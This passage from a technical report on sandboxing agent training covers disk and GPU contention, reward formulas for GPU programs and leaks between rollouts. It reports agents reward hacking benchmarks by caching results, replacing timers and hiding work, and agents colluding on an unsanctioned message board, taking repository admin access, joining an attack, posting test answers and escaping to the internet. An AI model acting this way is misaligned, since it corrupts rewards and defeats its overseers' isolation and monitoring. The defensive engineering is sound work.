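A full disk can stop every rollout that writes to it. Agents usually fill a disk by accident, as in the DSec case, where an agent ran the command "yes" and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of the command's output. A quota on the agent's own files may not cover this output, because the platform records it.

Amazon's command service had a related fault. Yan and colleagues tested it with a command that printed without end. The old version kept the output in memory, reached the container's 2 GiB limit after 9.63 seconds, and was killed by the kernel. The current version stores only a limited amount. In the same test, it discarded most of about 5 GiB of output and stopped the command at its normal time limit of 20 seconds. It has to keep reading after it stops storing, because a program will eventually block if nothing reads its output.

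Output held in a sandbox's own memory counts toward that sandbox's limit, so it doesn't affect other rollouts, but output written to a shared disk takes space from all of them. A limit on recorded output prevents both faults, and the operator can set it well below the size of the disk because an agent can't read gigabytes of text.

The files an agent writes need their own limit. A microVM's virtual disk has a fixed size. For containers, some filesystems support directory quotas, and Kubernetes can remove a pod that exceeds its temporary storage limit. But Kubernetes checks usage only periodically, so a process that writes quickly may fill the disk between checks. Many small files can also use up the filesystem's inodes, the records it needs for each file, while gigabytes of space remain free. Programs then report "no space left on device", the same message they give when file watches run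 out.

Du and colleagues reduce disk traffic by unpacking packages in memory. Linux normally counts these files toward the sandbox's memory limit, so a large installation might cause an out-of-memory kill in its own sandbox instead of slowing other rollouts through disk use. That is usually better for a training run because it affects only one rollout, but the memory limit has to leave room for the unpacked files.

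### Image downloads during a burst

Rollouts compete for the disk's read and write speed as well as its space. The heaviest demand often comes from starting other rollouts. Normally, the host has to download a container's complete image and unpack it to disk before the container can start. When thousands of containers start together, this traffic competes with commands and tests that are already running.

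Huang and colleagues measured such a burst with 8,192 containers on ten nodes. With complete image downloads, the tasks took more than 60 minutes, 1.71 times as long as the roughly 35 minutes they took when every image was already on the node. Each node also wrote over 1,600 GB to disk, compared with about 600 GB when the images were already there.

Most of the delay came at the beginning, while containers waited for their images. The experiment doesn't show how much the downloads slowed sandboxes that were already running, or whether any reward changed. As described earlier, the KwaiKAT team's image downloads did lead to timeouts that invalidated rollouts.

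Loading images on demand avoids most of this work. The container starts immediately, and the host fetches file data when a program first reads it. In DeepSeek's samples, containers read only 4.2–13.3% of the data in their images. With on-demand loading, the burst took about 35 minutes, as fast as with local images, and each node wrote about 700 GB.

Du and colleagues found similar savings with 100 task images. Disk writes fell from 65.6 GB to 5.29 GB and network traffic from 21.6 GB to 1.59 GB. The slowest start became 23 times faster. But the first read of a file inside the container is slower because the data comes over the network, so some of the delay moves from before the rollout into the rollout itself, where it counts toward the agent's time limits.

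Amazon keeps complete images on fast local disks and deletes old ones when space runs short. It didn't adopt on-demand loading because that would require additional software on every node. In its records, the median sandbox took 17.4 seconds to create when the node had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it didn't. The difference is small for most rollouts, but it can push startup past a fixed limit and leave a rollout without a result. In a check of 280 tasks, nine got no verdict because the 120-second limit for starting the sandbox included the download. Yan and colleagues then let each job set its own limit.

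Caching works well for Amazon because its training runs used only 24 to 88 container images each. On DeepSeek's platform, half of the images in a job served three sandboxes or fewer, and the images in use during one week took up more than 130 TB. A node there can't hold enough of them for a local cache to help much.

Operators can also limit each control group's disk speed. This protects running sandboxes from one agent that writes constantly, but the container software usually downloads the images, so those downloads need a separate limit. Starting fewer sandboxes per second spreads the downloads out but makes startup slower.

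### Reserving resources or overcommitting them

How well these limits protect a rollout depends on whether the operator reserves its full share of the machine or overcommits.

Amazon's Sandman reserves much more CPU and memory than its sandboxes use. In a sample of 198 sandboxes, average use was 10.5% of the reserved CPU and 1.9% of the reserved memory. Yan and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes cost only 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs in the same training runs, so overcommitting CPU and memory could save only a little. If overcommitment led to more failed rollouts or false rewards, the wasted GPU time could easily cost more than it saved.

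Full reservation would be hard at DeepSeek's scale. One DSec unit has about 160 nodes with 250 TB of memory in total, and has run more than 380,000 sandboxes at once. Reserving 8 GiB for each sandbox, as Amazon does, would take about 13 times the unit's memory.

DSec makes overcommitment safer in several ways. For each request, the scheduler picks a few suitable nodes at random and chooses the least loaded. This avoids sending a whole burst of requests to the node that looked emptiest a moment ago. The chosen node then checks its own resources and can refuse the sandbox, because the scheduler's information may be out of date.

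Other mechanisms reduce the memory that waiting sandboxes hold. In tests with microVMs, sharing one copy of common files lowered the host's peak memory use by 40.2%. A separate method returns memory to the host when it holds file data that a microVM hasn't used for some time. This lowered memory use over the whole test by 21.2% but hardly changed the peak. Since a host runs out of memory at its peak, only sharing directly reduces the risk that processes are killed for lack of memory. Sharing also raised peak CPU use from 26.5% to 41.4% of the host's capacity, so it may not suit a machine that is short of CPU time.

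When a DeepSeek training job loses its GPUs to other work, its sandboxes would otherwise sit idle in memory. The training software has DSec pause them, and DSec moves their memory to disk until the next request.

Huang and colleagues report stable operation at high density, but don't report how often overcommitment changed a reward. Sandman's approach is easier to defend on correctness, though it doesn't remove all competition for resources. A sandbox with two reserved CPUs may still share a physical core with another, and Kubernetes doesn't reserve disk speed or memory bandwidth. On the machine type that holds 21 sandboxes, the sandboxes reserve only 42 of the 96 CPUs. The unreserved CPUs make contention less likely, although Amazon did not leave them free for that reason.

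A shortage of CPU slows rollouts down, while a shortage of memory kills them, so it makes sense for an operator to reserve memory more fully than CPU. The operator can also reserve CPU only during grading. In 3,699 training rollouts that Du and colleagues timed, grading took 3.9% of the average duration and the agent's own work took 91.3%. Fully reserving CPU during grading would therefore protect the tests while tying up that CPU for only a small part of the average rollout. Half of the gradings finished within about four seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 15 minutes, so the operator would need enough reserved grading slots to keep a few slow test suites from holding up the rest.

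## Sharing GPUs between rollouts

Two kinds of task need a graphics processor (GPU) inside the rollout. In model-training tasks, such as those in *Singularity-Bench*, the agent trains another model and the grader measures how well that model performs. In GPU-programming tasks, the agent writes a small program that runs on the GPU itself, for example to multiply matrices. Engineers call this program a kernel, but we use "GPU program" to avoid confusion with the operating system's kernel, which is unrelated.

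A GPU program has to be fast as well as correct, so the reward usually depends on its measured running time. Any slowdown can therefore change the reward, even if the program finishes well within its time limit.

### Running time as a reward

*Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, a 2026 survey, lists several systems that train models to write GPU programs by reinforcement learning. One of the first was described by Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 tasks. Their grader compares the model's program with a reference written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A wrong program scores zero, and a correct one scores:

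score = 0.3 + reference time / program time

Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the agent's program takes 5, for a score of 2.3. If another rollout on the same GPU slows the program to 6.25 milliseconds, the same code scores 1.9. If it slows only the reference, to 12.5 milliseconds, the same code scores 2.8.

The error also affects the rewards of other turns and rollouts. In Kevin's final training run, each rollout has four turns, and the model can improve its program after each one. The reward for a turn includes the scores of later turns, discounted by a factor of 0.4 per turn. If contention lowers the fourth turn's score by 0.4, the third turn's reward falls by 0.16, the second's by 0.064 and the first's by about 0.026. The trainer then normalises the rewards of all 64 turns from the task's 16 rollouts together, so every advantage in the group changes a little.

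The model also sees each version's measured speedup before writing the next one, so a falsely low measurement could lead it to abandon a change that worked.

Other teams limit the effect of timing errors on rewards. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) caps the speedup at 3, partly so that a rare timing error can't produce a huge reward. The cap doesn't help when an error makes a program appear slower than it is. The method also adds later rewards to earlier turns without a discount, so an error in the last turn's reward is added in full to every earlier turn.

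*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the continuous score with four levels. A wrong program gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the program is more than 5% faster than PyTorch's ordinary mode, and to 3 if it also beats PyTorch's optimising compiler by more than 5%. Small timing errors then change the reward only if the program is close to a threshold. For example, if the compiled version takes 10 milliseconds and the agent's program takes 9, a 6% slowdown in the agent's program reduces its measured advantage from 10% to 4.6% and its reward from 3 to 2.

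Dai and colleagues' trained model beat the compiler on 96.8% of test problems with the stepped reward and 60.4% with the raw speedup as the reward. They attribute the difference to noisy running times, outliers and a bias toward easy tasks, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes. It shows that the form of the reward matters, but not how much contention would matter, because the GPUs weren't shared.

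In model-training tasks, GPU contention can change what the agent produces. If the agent has an hour to train a model and gets only half the GPU's speed, it completes about half as many training steps. Even if the grader scores the finished model correctly, the score partly reflects how heavily other rollouts were using the GPU.

### Leftover memory

Requesting GPU memory from the driver is slow, so PyTorch uses a caching allocator. When a program frees a buffer, the allocator keeps the memory and reuses it for a later request of a suitable size, without erasing the old contents. A program that asks for an uncleared output buffer can therefore receive one that still contains earlier results.

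Baronio and colleagues found a bug of this kind in KernelBench, the benchmark that supplied Kevin's tasks. The grader ran the reference immediately before the agent's program, which then received the memory that still held the reference's correct output.

Suppose the answer is 1,000 numbers and the agent's program computes only the first 250. The other 750 are already in the buffer from the reference run, so the grader finds 1,000 correct numbers and passes the program. Since the program does only a quarter of the work, it may also appear very fast. Under Kevin's formula, it could score about 4.3 when it should score zero.

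Testing with random inputs doesn't expose this bug, because the reference has just processed the same inputs and left the right answer in memory. Baronio and colleagues fixed it by running the agent's program before the reference. A grader could also fill free memory with invalid values before running the agent's program, so that any part of the output the program failed to compute would cause an error.

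This happened within a single evaluation process, not between rollouts. The same mechanism could leak data between rollouts if one long-running worker process graded both. Rollouts of the same task request output buffers of the same size, so rollout B could easily receive memory that rollout A's grading had just released. If the grader used the same random seed for both, the old contents would also be the correct answer for B. Running the agent's program before the reference would not prevent this, because the answer would come from A's grading.

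With different inputs, the leftover numbers would be wrong but could still cause inconsistent results. For example, a faulty program that assumes its buffer starts at zero might pass in a new process and fail in a reused one.

Setting PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING turns off PyTorch's cache, so freed memory goes back to the driver. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, doesn't guarantee that newly allocated memory is clear. The same process may get back memory that still holds its old data.

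A reused process can carry over altered functions as well as memory. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 GPU programming problems. While building it, the team ran optimising agents on the problems and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. Some submissions stored a result during the correctness check and returned it during timing. Others replaced the function that measures elapsed time. In a shared worker, the replaced function would remain in place for the next rollout and corrupt its reward too.

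SOL-ExecBench prevents this by compiling and running each submission in its own subprocess. Liu and colleagues do the same during training. DeepSeek speeds up GPU tasks with a pool of Python processes that have already loaded their libraries. A pool like this is safe from leftover data in the allocator only if each process exits after handling one request.

Separate processes normally can't read each other's GPU memory while they run. On GPUs older than NVIDIA's Volta generation (2017), however, processes that share a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) also share one address space. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, a program that writes outside its own buffer on these GPUs can change another process's data without causing an error. On Volta and later GPUs, each process has a separate address space.

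Even with address isolation, data left in GPU memory when a process exits can leak to the next process that receives that memory, unless the driver clears it first. CUDA's allocation function doesn't guarantee that memory is cleared, so an operator who relies on clearing should test it on the driver in use.

### Crashes and exhausted memory

Programs written by a model in training often read or write memory outside their buffers. On a GPU, this can leave the process unable to do any more GPU work until it restarts. If the grader runs inside the training process, one bad program can stop the whole run. Baronio and colleagues moved their evaluation into a sandbox for this reason.

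Liu and colleagues use a parent process that never uses the GPU and starts a new child process for each evaluation. If a program crashes, its child process ends and the parent can start the next one. A separate monitor restarts failed workers and gives their unfinished tasks to healthy ones.

*MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write programs for Moore Threads GPUs, also assigns each run a specific GPU and a separate process, and it limits retries. Without a limit, a program that crashes its worker could go back into the queue and crash one worker after another, delaying every rollout that needs a GPU.

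Separate processes offer less protection under MPS, which lets several processes run work on one GPU at the same time. NVIDIA's *CUDA Multi Process Service Overview* describes it as a tool for cooperative applications, typically the parallel parts of one scientific program. Those processes usually succeed or fail together anyway, but one rollout's failure must not bring down the others.

A fatal fault in one MPS process can end the others on the same GPU. In a November 2025 server log posted to NVIDIA's developer forum (*Mps server meet sticky error when one process have segmentation fault*), one process hit a fatal GPU error, and the server marked it and a second process for shutdown within the same millisecond. If these had been two rollouts, the second would have lost its work because of a bug in the first.

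NVIDIA warns that killing an MPS process before its GPU work has finished can leave other processes hung or cause failures and corruption. Trainers routinely kill rollouts that exceed their time limit, so if one agent's program loops endlessly, killing that program could harm other rollouts that share the GPU.

GPU memory can also run out. The usual control group memory limit covers only the host's memory, so one rollout can take nearly all the memory on a shared GPU while staying within its limit. The caching allocator makes this worse by keeping memory that the rollout has freed. Another rollout then gets an out-of-memory error even though much of the GPU's memory is idle.

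In a model-training task, the agent may respond to that error by choosing a smaller model or processing fewer examples at a time, and either change can affect the final score.

MPS has a setting that caps each process's GPU memory. In a 2023 forum post, *Sudden segmentation fault when using MPS daemon*, a user with about 20 containers on four servers reported that the cap worked, but that applications sometimes lost their connection to MPS and could not restart. One report doesn't establish how common this is, but it is a reason for operators to test the shared MPS service as well as the memory cap.

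### Keeping running times comparable

Rollouts that run on one GPU at the same time compete for its compute units, cache and memory bandwidth. They also share its power and cooling. A GPU adjusts its clock speed according to load and temperature, so a demanding rollout can slow the card even for work that uses a different part of it. It can also leave the card hot for the next rollout.

Interruptions distort the timing of short programs the most. If an interruption adds 0.1 milliseconds, a program that should take 10 milliseconds appears 1% slower, while one that should take 0.2 milliseconds appears 50% slower. This can reduce the rewards of the best solutions most. Suppose the reference takes 1 millisecond and two agents write programs that take 0.5 and 0.2 milliseconds, for true speedups of 2 and 5. If every measurement includes an extra 0.1 milliseconds, the measured speedups are 1.83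 and 3.67, a drop of about 8% for the slower program and 27% for the faster one.

Larger inputs reduce this problem because they make the programs run longer. Baronio and colleagues enlarged the inputs of some KernelBench tasks where the fixed overhead of starting a GPU program had taken up much of the running time. Dai and colleagues kept only training tasks whose reference implementation runs in 1 to 100 milliseconds.

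SOL-ExecBench has the most detailed safeguards for timing. It was built for evaluation, but a training grader can use the same methods. For each submission, the grader runs the program 10 times without timing it, then times 50 runs in each of three trials and reports the mean. Each safeguard addresses a different source of error:

| Safeguard | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run one benchmark at a time on each GPU | Competition from another submission during timing |
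| Overwrite a 256 MB buffer before every timed run | Faster runs because the cache still holds earlier data |
| Copy the inputs to new addresses for every run | Reuse of data that an earlier run changed |
| Shift memory addresses by 256 bytes each time | Programs that recognise an address and return a stored answer |
| Lock the clock speed, at 1,500 MHz on a B200 GPU | Differences caused by changing clock speeds |
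| Stop a submission after 300 seconds | A program that never releases the GPU |

Clearing the cache removes what earlier work left there, but a concurrent rollout can refill it during a measurement, so the first safeguard is still necessary. Even with its clock locked, a GPU may slow down when it reaches its power or temperature limit.

The grader also has to make sure earlier work has finished. In Lin and colleagues' tests, some agents hid work from the timer by running it in background threads or separate GPU queues. If that work continued after the measurement, it could slow the next rollout on the same GPU. SOL-ExecBench disallows the extra queues, checks for new threads and waits for all outstanding GPU work.

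Repeating measurements reduces the effect of occasional interference. *rl-triton* (2026), which measures GPU programs on rented cloud machines, takes the median of 50 runs in each of five trials and reports the lowest median. Suppose the medians are 1.00, 1.01, 1.00, 1.30 and 1.02 milliseconds. The minimum is 1.00, but the mean is 1.07, which is far enough from the typical value to change a reward with a 5% threshold. If another job keeps the GPU busy during all five trials, however, every median will be too high, including the lowest.

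Timing the reference program right before or after the agent's program can cancel part of a steady slowdown, because both times increase. It doesn't help when another rollout uses the GPU during only one of the two measurements. Using a reference time measured earlier on an otherwise idle GPU avoids false speedups caused by a slowed reference, but any contention while the agent's program runs still makes that program look slower than it is.

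Measuring all of a task's rollouts on one GPU also helps, because differences in speed between GPUs then have little effect on the comparison. Kevin's training system does this by assigning one task to each of its eight GPUs. Each GPU generates 16 programs for its task, then the system moves the model to the host's memory and evaluates the programs on the same GPU.

### Four ways to divide a GPU

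Operators can give each rollout a whole GPU or share one between rollouts in three ways. Time-slicing lets processes take turns on the GPU, while Multi-Process Service (MPS) allows them to run at the same time. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a supported card into hardware partitions, each with its own compute units and memory.

| Method | Memory | Faults | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate addresses; one process can use most of the card's memory unless the operator adds a cap | Usually end only the process that caused them; a reset of the card ends all | Other processes' turns can lengthen a measurement, and the cache is shared |
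| MPS | Separate addresses on Volta and later; optional cap for each process | Can end every process on the GPU | Operator can limit compute use; cache and memory bandwidth are shared |
| MIG | Fixed amount for each partition | Normally stay within one partition; a reset of the card ends all | Separate compute units, cache and memory bandwidth; power and cooling are shared |
| Exclusive GPU | Whole card | No other rollout on the card | No competition on the card; host CPU is still shared |

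Time-slicing can provide stronger isolation when it is part of a virtual machine system. NVIDIA's technical brief on the A100 compares MIG with virtual GPUs that take turns on the hardware. Both isolate memory addresses and tolerate faults, but only MIG provides dedicated compute resources, and NVIDIA rates it higher for fault tolerance and fast response. The A100 supports up to seven MIG partitions or ten time-shared virtual GPUs.

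Sharing saves money only when rollouts leave part of the GPU unused. In training slides, OLCF (2021), the Oak Ridge computing centre in the United States, recommends MPS for programs too small to fill a GPU and notes that sharing a fully used GPU can't produce results any faster. For timed rollouts, sharing a full GPU would add measurement errors with no benefit.

DeepSeek's DSec platform (Huang et al.) lets several containers share a GPU when speed doesn't affect the result. For timed tests of GPU programs, it divides each GPU with MIG and gives each test exclusive use of a partition. Several tests can then run on one GPU without competing for its compute units, though they can still affect its temperature and power.

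A MIG partition is also smaller than a full GPU, so the best program for one may not be the best for the other. Baronio and colleagues similarly say their results are accurate only for the input sizes and GPU model they used. All rollouts of a task should therefore use partitions of the same size, and so should the run that sets the reference time. MIG is less suitable for model-training tasks that need several GPUs because, according to NVIDIA's comparison, it doesn't support NVLink, the fast connection between cards.

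Dai et al. and Liu et al. both give each evaluation exclusive use of a whole GPU. This doesn't require one GPU per rollout, because an agent needs the GPU only while its program runs. In CUDA Agent, ordinary containers handle editing and compilation, and a separate pool of 128 GPUs handles testing and timing. With 1,024 rollouts in a batch, the pool has one GPU for every eight rollouts. DeepSeek and the MusaCoder team also compile programs on CPUs first, and in MusaCoder's system a program that fails to compile never reaches a GPU.

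Rollouts then compete for a place in the queue instead of for the GPU. Waiting in the queue doesn't change a job's measured running time, but it can change the reward if the wait counts toward the rollout's time limit. An agent that tests its program often would wait more often and could run out of time when the queue is long. The trainer can avoid this by pausing the rollout's clock while a job is in the queue and starting the job's own time limit only when the job gets a GPU.

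## Preventing rollouts from passing information to each other

An information leak between rollouts can distort results without producing an error message. Both rollouts may run normally and the grader may score both correctly, but one result depends partly on the other rollout's work. Training and evaluation both assume that attempts are independent.

### What copying does to rewards and success rates

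Suppose only one of eight rollouts solves a task, which gives it an advantage of +2.65. If three others find its patch and submit copies, the solver and the three copiers each get an advantage of +1. The update then reinforces one rollout that solved the task and three that searched for another rollout's patch. If all seven others copy the patch, the rewards are equal and the real solution has no effect on the update.

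Copying also distorts pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Evaluators often estimate it from a larger pool of attempts. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, call the measure best@k and calculate it from n attempts, s of them successful:

best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in eight attempts, the estimate for k = 4 is 50%. If three of the other attempts copy that solution, the estimate rises to 98.6%, although the model is no better at the task.

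Sharing can also lower the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, because agents that read one another's notes may all pursue the same idea, which Park and colleagues call herding. If each attempt has a 20% chance, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds 83% of the time. If the eight behave like only three independent attempts, the figure drops to 49%.

One way to look for lost independence is to compare what the agents explored. *Ask on Demand* (2026), a study of communication between parallel agents, lists the distinct resources that each agent accessed, such as the products it viewed in a simulated shop. For agents i and j with lists E_i and E_j, the distance is:

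1 − |E_i ∩ E_j| / |E_i ∪ E_j|

If two agents each viewed three products and had two in common, they viewed four different products in total, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The average over all pairs measures the group's diversity. Rollouts of one task overlap even without a leak, so an operator would need to compare this average with one from rollouts known to be isolated. The measure can also miss an agent that explores widely and then copies the answer.

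### How much sharing can change results

Park and colleagues measured the effect of sharing by deliberately allowing it. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents work out the rules of unfamiliar grid games by playing them. They chose a model that fails most of the games because newer models solve them too easily to show a difference. The agents in a team worked in one container, each with a private scratch directory, and posted their findings, failures and scores in a common directory. Each agent had the same action budget as an agent working alone.

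Teams of three cleared a whole game in 4.6% of trials, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. It took 13 independent agents to match the team. Teams of five reached 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents, and it took 33 to match them. The paper summarises this as k communicating agents matching 4k independent ones, though the ratio was 4.3 for three agents and 6.6 for five. The gains came from a few games. Teams of five succeeded 65% of the time in one game that no agent had solved in 64 solo trials.

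Sharing helps most when a task has several steps and agents can check their progress. Suppose agent A takes 10 minutes on the first step and 50 on the second, while agent B takes 40 and 15. Working alone, B finishes first, in 55 minutes. If B can start from A's completed first step, they finish in 25. This assumes B can use A's work immediately, which real agents often can't.

A trainer assigns a reward to every rollout, so the average agent matters more than the best one. Park and colleagues also scored agents on how few actions they needed compared with human players. Agents working alone averaged 3.8%, and agents in teams of five averaged 8.9%. If a leak between training rollouts had a similar effect, the reward curve would rise even if the model had learned nothing about the task.

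Sharing did not always help. Independent agents did better early on, up to about 400,000 output tokens each, because teams first spent effort on coordination. In two games, five communicating agents splitting one agent's action budget did worse than a single agent with the whole budget.

Communicating agents also did no better than independent ones on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pairs of communicating agents solved 60.67% of the tasks, while at least one of two independent agents solved 62.36%. The official tests run only after the agents finish, so agents can't reliably tell which partial solutions are worth adopting. The experiment was small, with two trials of the pairs and four of single agents. Coding tasks with hidden tests are more like Terminal-Bench, so seeing another agent's unfinished work would probably help less on them than on ARC-AGI-3. But a single agent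 solved only 52.53% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so unknowingly counting a communicating pair as one agent would overstate the success rate by about eight percentage points.

Shared notes do not always prevent wasted work either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents rewriting a software library in assembly language. Within 13 minutes, two of them built the same two features, and the second versions did not improve the best score. One duplication happened even though an agent had announced its plan in the shared notes.

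The agents in these studies were allowed to share information and had tools for doing so. An accidental leak would usually help agents less, so the ARC-AGI-3 figures show how much sharing can change results but don't measure its effect in ordinary training.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI created a channel to communicate with each other. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

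METR studied evaluation runs that tested the agents' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. The message board in these runs arose because the permissions agents needed to install software also let them leave messages in an internal package repository. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May, but METR did not investigate those.

The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but many of the sandboxes could write to the same outside service, whether or not they were on the same host. The Stack reports that OpenAI's Abhishek Bhardwaj had argued in a talk for running agents in microVMs instead of containers, but neither kind of sandbox by itself stops agents from passing information through an outside service that they can all write to.

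Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. Agents from batches launched two and three days later also joined. Some agents with the same task formed teams to solve it or cheat on it, so their attempts were not independent.

Sharing could also make an agent fail. Some agents risked their own tasks in experiments meant to help the others understand the scorer, and METR saw cases where this crashed or ended the agent's run. In training, a zero for such a rollout would be a poor measure of how well the model could do the assigned task. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period under investigation, so the incident does not show that sharing raised their scores.

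These counts are approximate because METR's investigators used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, and their data was missing a small part of the activity.

Agents can also pass information through a website that the operator doesn't control. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages to a German wiki over six weeks, using 3,700 names. Some of the messages contained test answers. The researchers who reported the messages thought the messages probably came from internal testing.

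### Defences and what they leave open

An operator first has to decide which agents may communicate. OpenAI says most of its training and evaluation settings are meant to keep agents isolated, but some tasks let a model delegate work to other agents. In those tasks, the team counts as one attempt. Its members can share a workspace, but other teams should not be able to read it.

Making shared services read-only removes the most convenient place to leave a message. Agents can still download packages, but can't upload, rename or label anything. This also prevents the accidental cache contamination described earlier. The read-only setting has to cover everything the service stores, because a download request alone may cause a package mirror to save new files or records. The operator can avoid this by preparing a fixed collection of packages before the run and serving it from storage the service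 can't change.

A fixed collection may lack a package that a task needs, and some tasks require a writable service, such as a database. Permission settings also fail if an agent takes control of the service. By the end of the period METR studied, agents had administrator access to the package repository. Read-only storage would still protect the packages in that case, but an administrator might be able to create another place to leave messages.

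Where agents need to write, each rollout should have its own storage area and its own identity, such as a token that expires when the rollout ends. The service can then reject requests for another rollout's files and record which rollout wrote each file, which it can't do if all rollouts use one account. Lists, search results and activity logs should also be separated by rollout, because they can reveal another rollout's work even when its files are private.

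Graders must also keep rollouts separate, since many rollouts may send their work to one scoring service. In the ARC-AGI-3 study and its companion experiments, separate trials shared no files or messages, and the scoring services returned feedback without exposing hidden test cases or stored program outputs. Giving each rollout its own identity does not help if the service has a bug that lets one user read another's data, or if an agent obtains another rollout's token.

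Deleting stored data between runs keeps later rollouts from reading what earlier ones wrote. The deletion must cover shared services as well as sandboxes. On OpenAI's system, a container reset returned an agent to an earlier state, but its messages remained on a message board. Deletion doesn't stop rollouts that run at the same time from exchanging information, and it doesn't fix the weakness that made the channel possible. According to Lena Park's report for Forkast, OpenAI deleted one message board in early July, and by 8 July the agents had set up another.

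Deleting such a board also doesn't undo what agents have learned if training has already rewarded them for looking for one. Deletion can destroy the evidence of which rollouts took part, so the operator should first save a copy where agents can't reach it. If answers are left inside a reused sandbox, the operator should reset the sandbox itself.

Agents working on the same task have the most useful information for each other. Placing their rollouts on different hosts removes channels between them through local files, local services and shared hardware. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported on a test described in OpenAI's October 2026 post *Securing our frontier model training environment*, in which agents asked to communicate between microVMs on shared hosts managed to do so, mostly with hints. The test doesn't show that agents do this on their own in training.

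Separate hosts would not have prevented the July message board, because a network service can connect agents on any number of machines. Rollouts of different tasks can also help each other by sharing general information, such as how a scorer works. Putting each rollout in a group of eight on a different host requires at least eight hosts, and one host's failure can then affect many groups. Most operators should close writable services first. Using different hosts is worth the extra constraint when a shared answer would be especially damaging, as in a final evaluation.

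Alerts on unexpected writes can catch what the other measures miss. A rollout that only needs to install packages shouldn't create anything in the package service, so even one write there can trigger an alert. For writable services, the operator can set an alert for any write outside the rollout's own area. These rules are simple and take few resources to run, but they can't detect messages hidden in permitted writes or sent through shared hardware.

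OpenAI also uses AI models to monitor agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company has added checks for agents trying to collaborate and limits communication to authorised agents. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new security controls, including more of this monitoring, would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training (Fortune, 2026).

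An alert limits the damage only if something stops the rollout quickly. In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent gained limited internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and a person ended the run about two and a half hours later. That delay would have been long enough for the July board to attract dozens of agents. The alert should therefore cut off access to the affected service automatically, and the service should log reads as well as writes, because a record of writes shows who posted an answer but not who used it.

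None of these internal controls covers a public website such as the German wiki. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored web pages instead. Diario TI also reports that outside evaluators had not verified all of the company's fixes.

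## Choosing the isolation boundary and resetting between episodes

Any of the defences described so far can fail, for example through a wrong mount, a kernel bug or a service that someone forgot to close. The number of rollouts affected depends on the boundary around each one, and how long the effects last depends on what the operator does with the sandbox afterwards. These choices are separate, so a microVM reused after a careless cleanup can pass more to the next rollout than a plain container that the operator deletes.

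### How the boundaries compare

Rollouts can also be isolated with gVisor or a full virtual machine. Google's gVisor gives each container a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host. This kernel handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel, so a rollout that crashes the substitute kernel normally loses only its own sandbox. Programs that need kernel features gVisor lacks will fail, and programs that make many system calls run more slowly. A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer, so it can boot Android or a commercial desktop system.

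| Boundary | What a kernel crash can stop | What may not run | Start time | Memory and density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory per rollout | Every rollout on the host | Tasks that need fixed ports or different system packages | Time to copy the task's files | Almost no overhead, and no limit per rollout |
| Container | Every container on that kernel | Tasks that need control of the kernel | 1.5–2.5 seconds in Amazon's tests | Little overhead; at least 3,200 on a DeepSeek node |
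| gVisor | Normally one sandbox | Programs that need missing kernel features | Under 200 milliseconds from a ready pool, according to Google | One substitute kernel per sandbox |
| MicroVM | Normally one sandbox | Systems other than Linux | 0.08 seconds to restore a small saved microVM in Amazon's tests | Own kernel and file cache; at least 800 on a DeepSeek node |
| Full virtual machine | Normally one sandbox | Very little | Slowest to boot | Highest overhead |

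The number of rollouts sharing a kernel matters more as crashes become more frequent. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 crashes its kernel. If every rollout has its own kernel, crashes end 0.01% of rollouts. With 21 rollouts on each kernel, they end about 0.2%, and with 1,000, about 10%. Operators can choose a number in between by running containers inside larger virtual machines, as DeepSeek does. Ten virtual machines with 100 containers each would reduce the loss to about 1%.

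The start times come from different tests and sandbox sizes, so they are only a rough guide. When Yan and colleagues at Amazon created sandboxes one at a time, three container managers took a median of 1.45 to 2.46 seconds. CubeSandbox, which restores saved microVMs instead of booting new ones, took 0.08 seconds for a smaller sandbox. In bursts of about 10,000 requests, CubeSandbox delivered usable sandboxes for at most 90% of requests, while Amazon's Sandman did so for all of them. But the team had tuned Sandman more, and CubeSandbox's readiness check didn't work on the test machines, so the result is weak evidence about microVMs in general.

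The gVisor figure is a vendor's claim, made in Google's tutorial *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* without a published measurement. It is the time to claim a sandbox that is already running. Claiming one of Amazon's ordinary containers from a similar pool took a median of about 0.12 seconds, so the speed comes from the pool rather than from gVisor.

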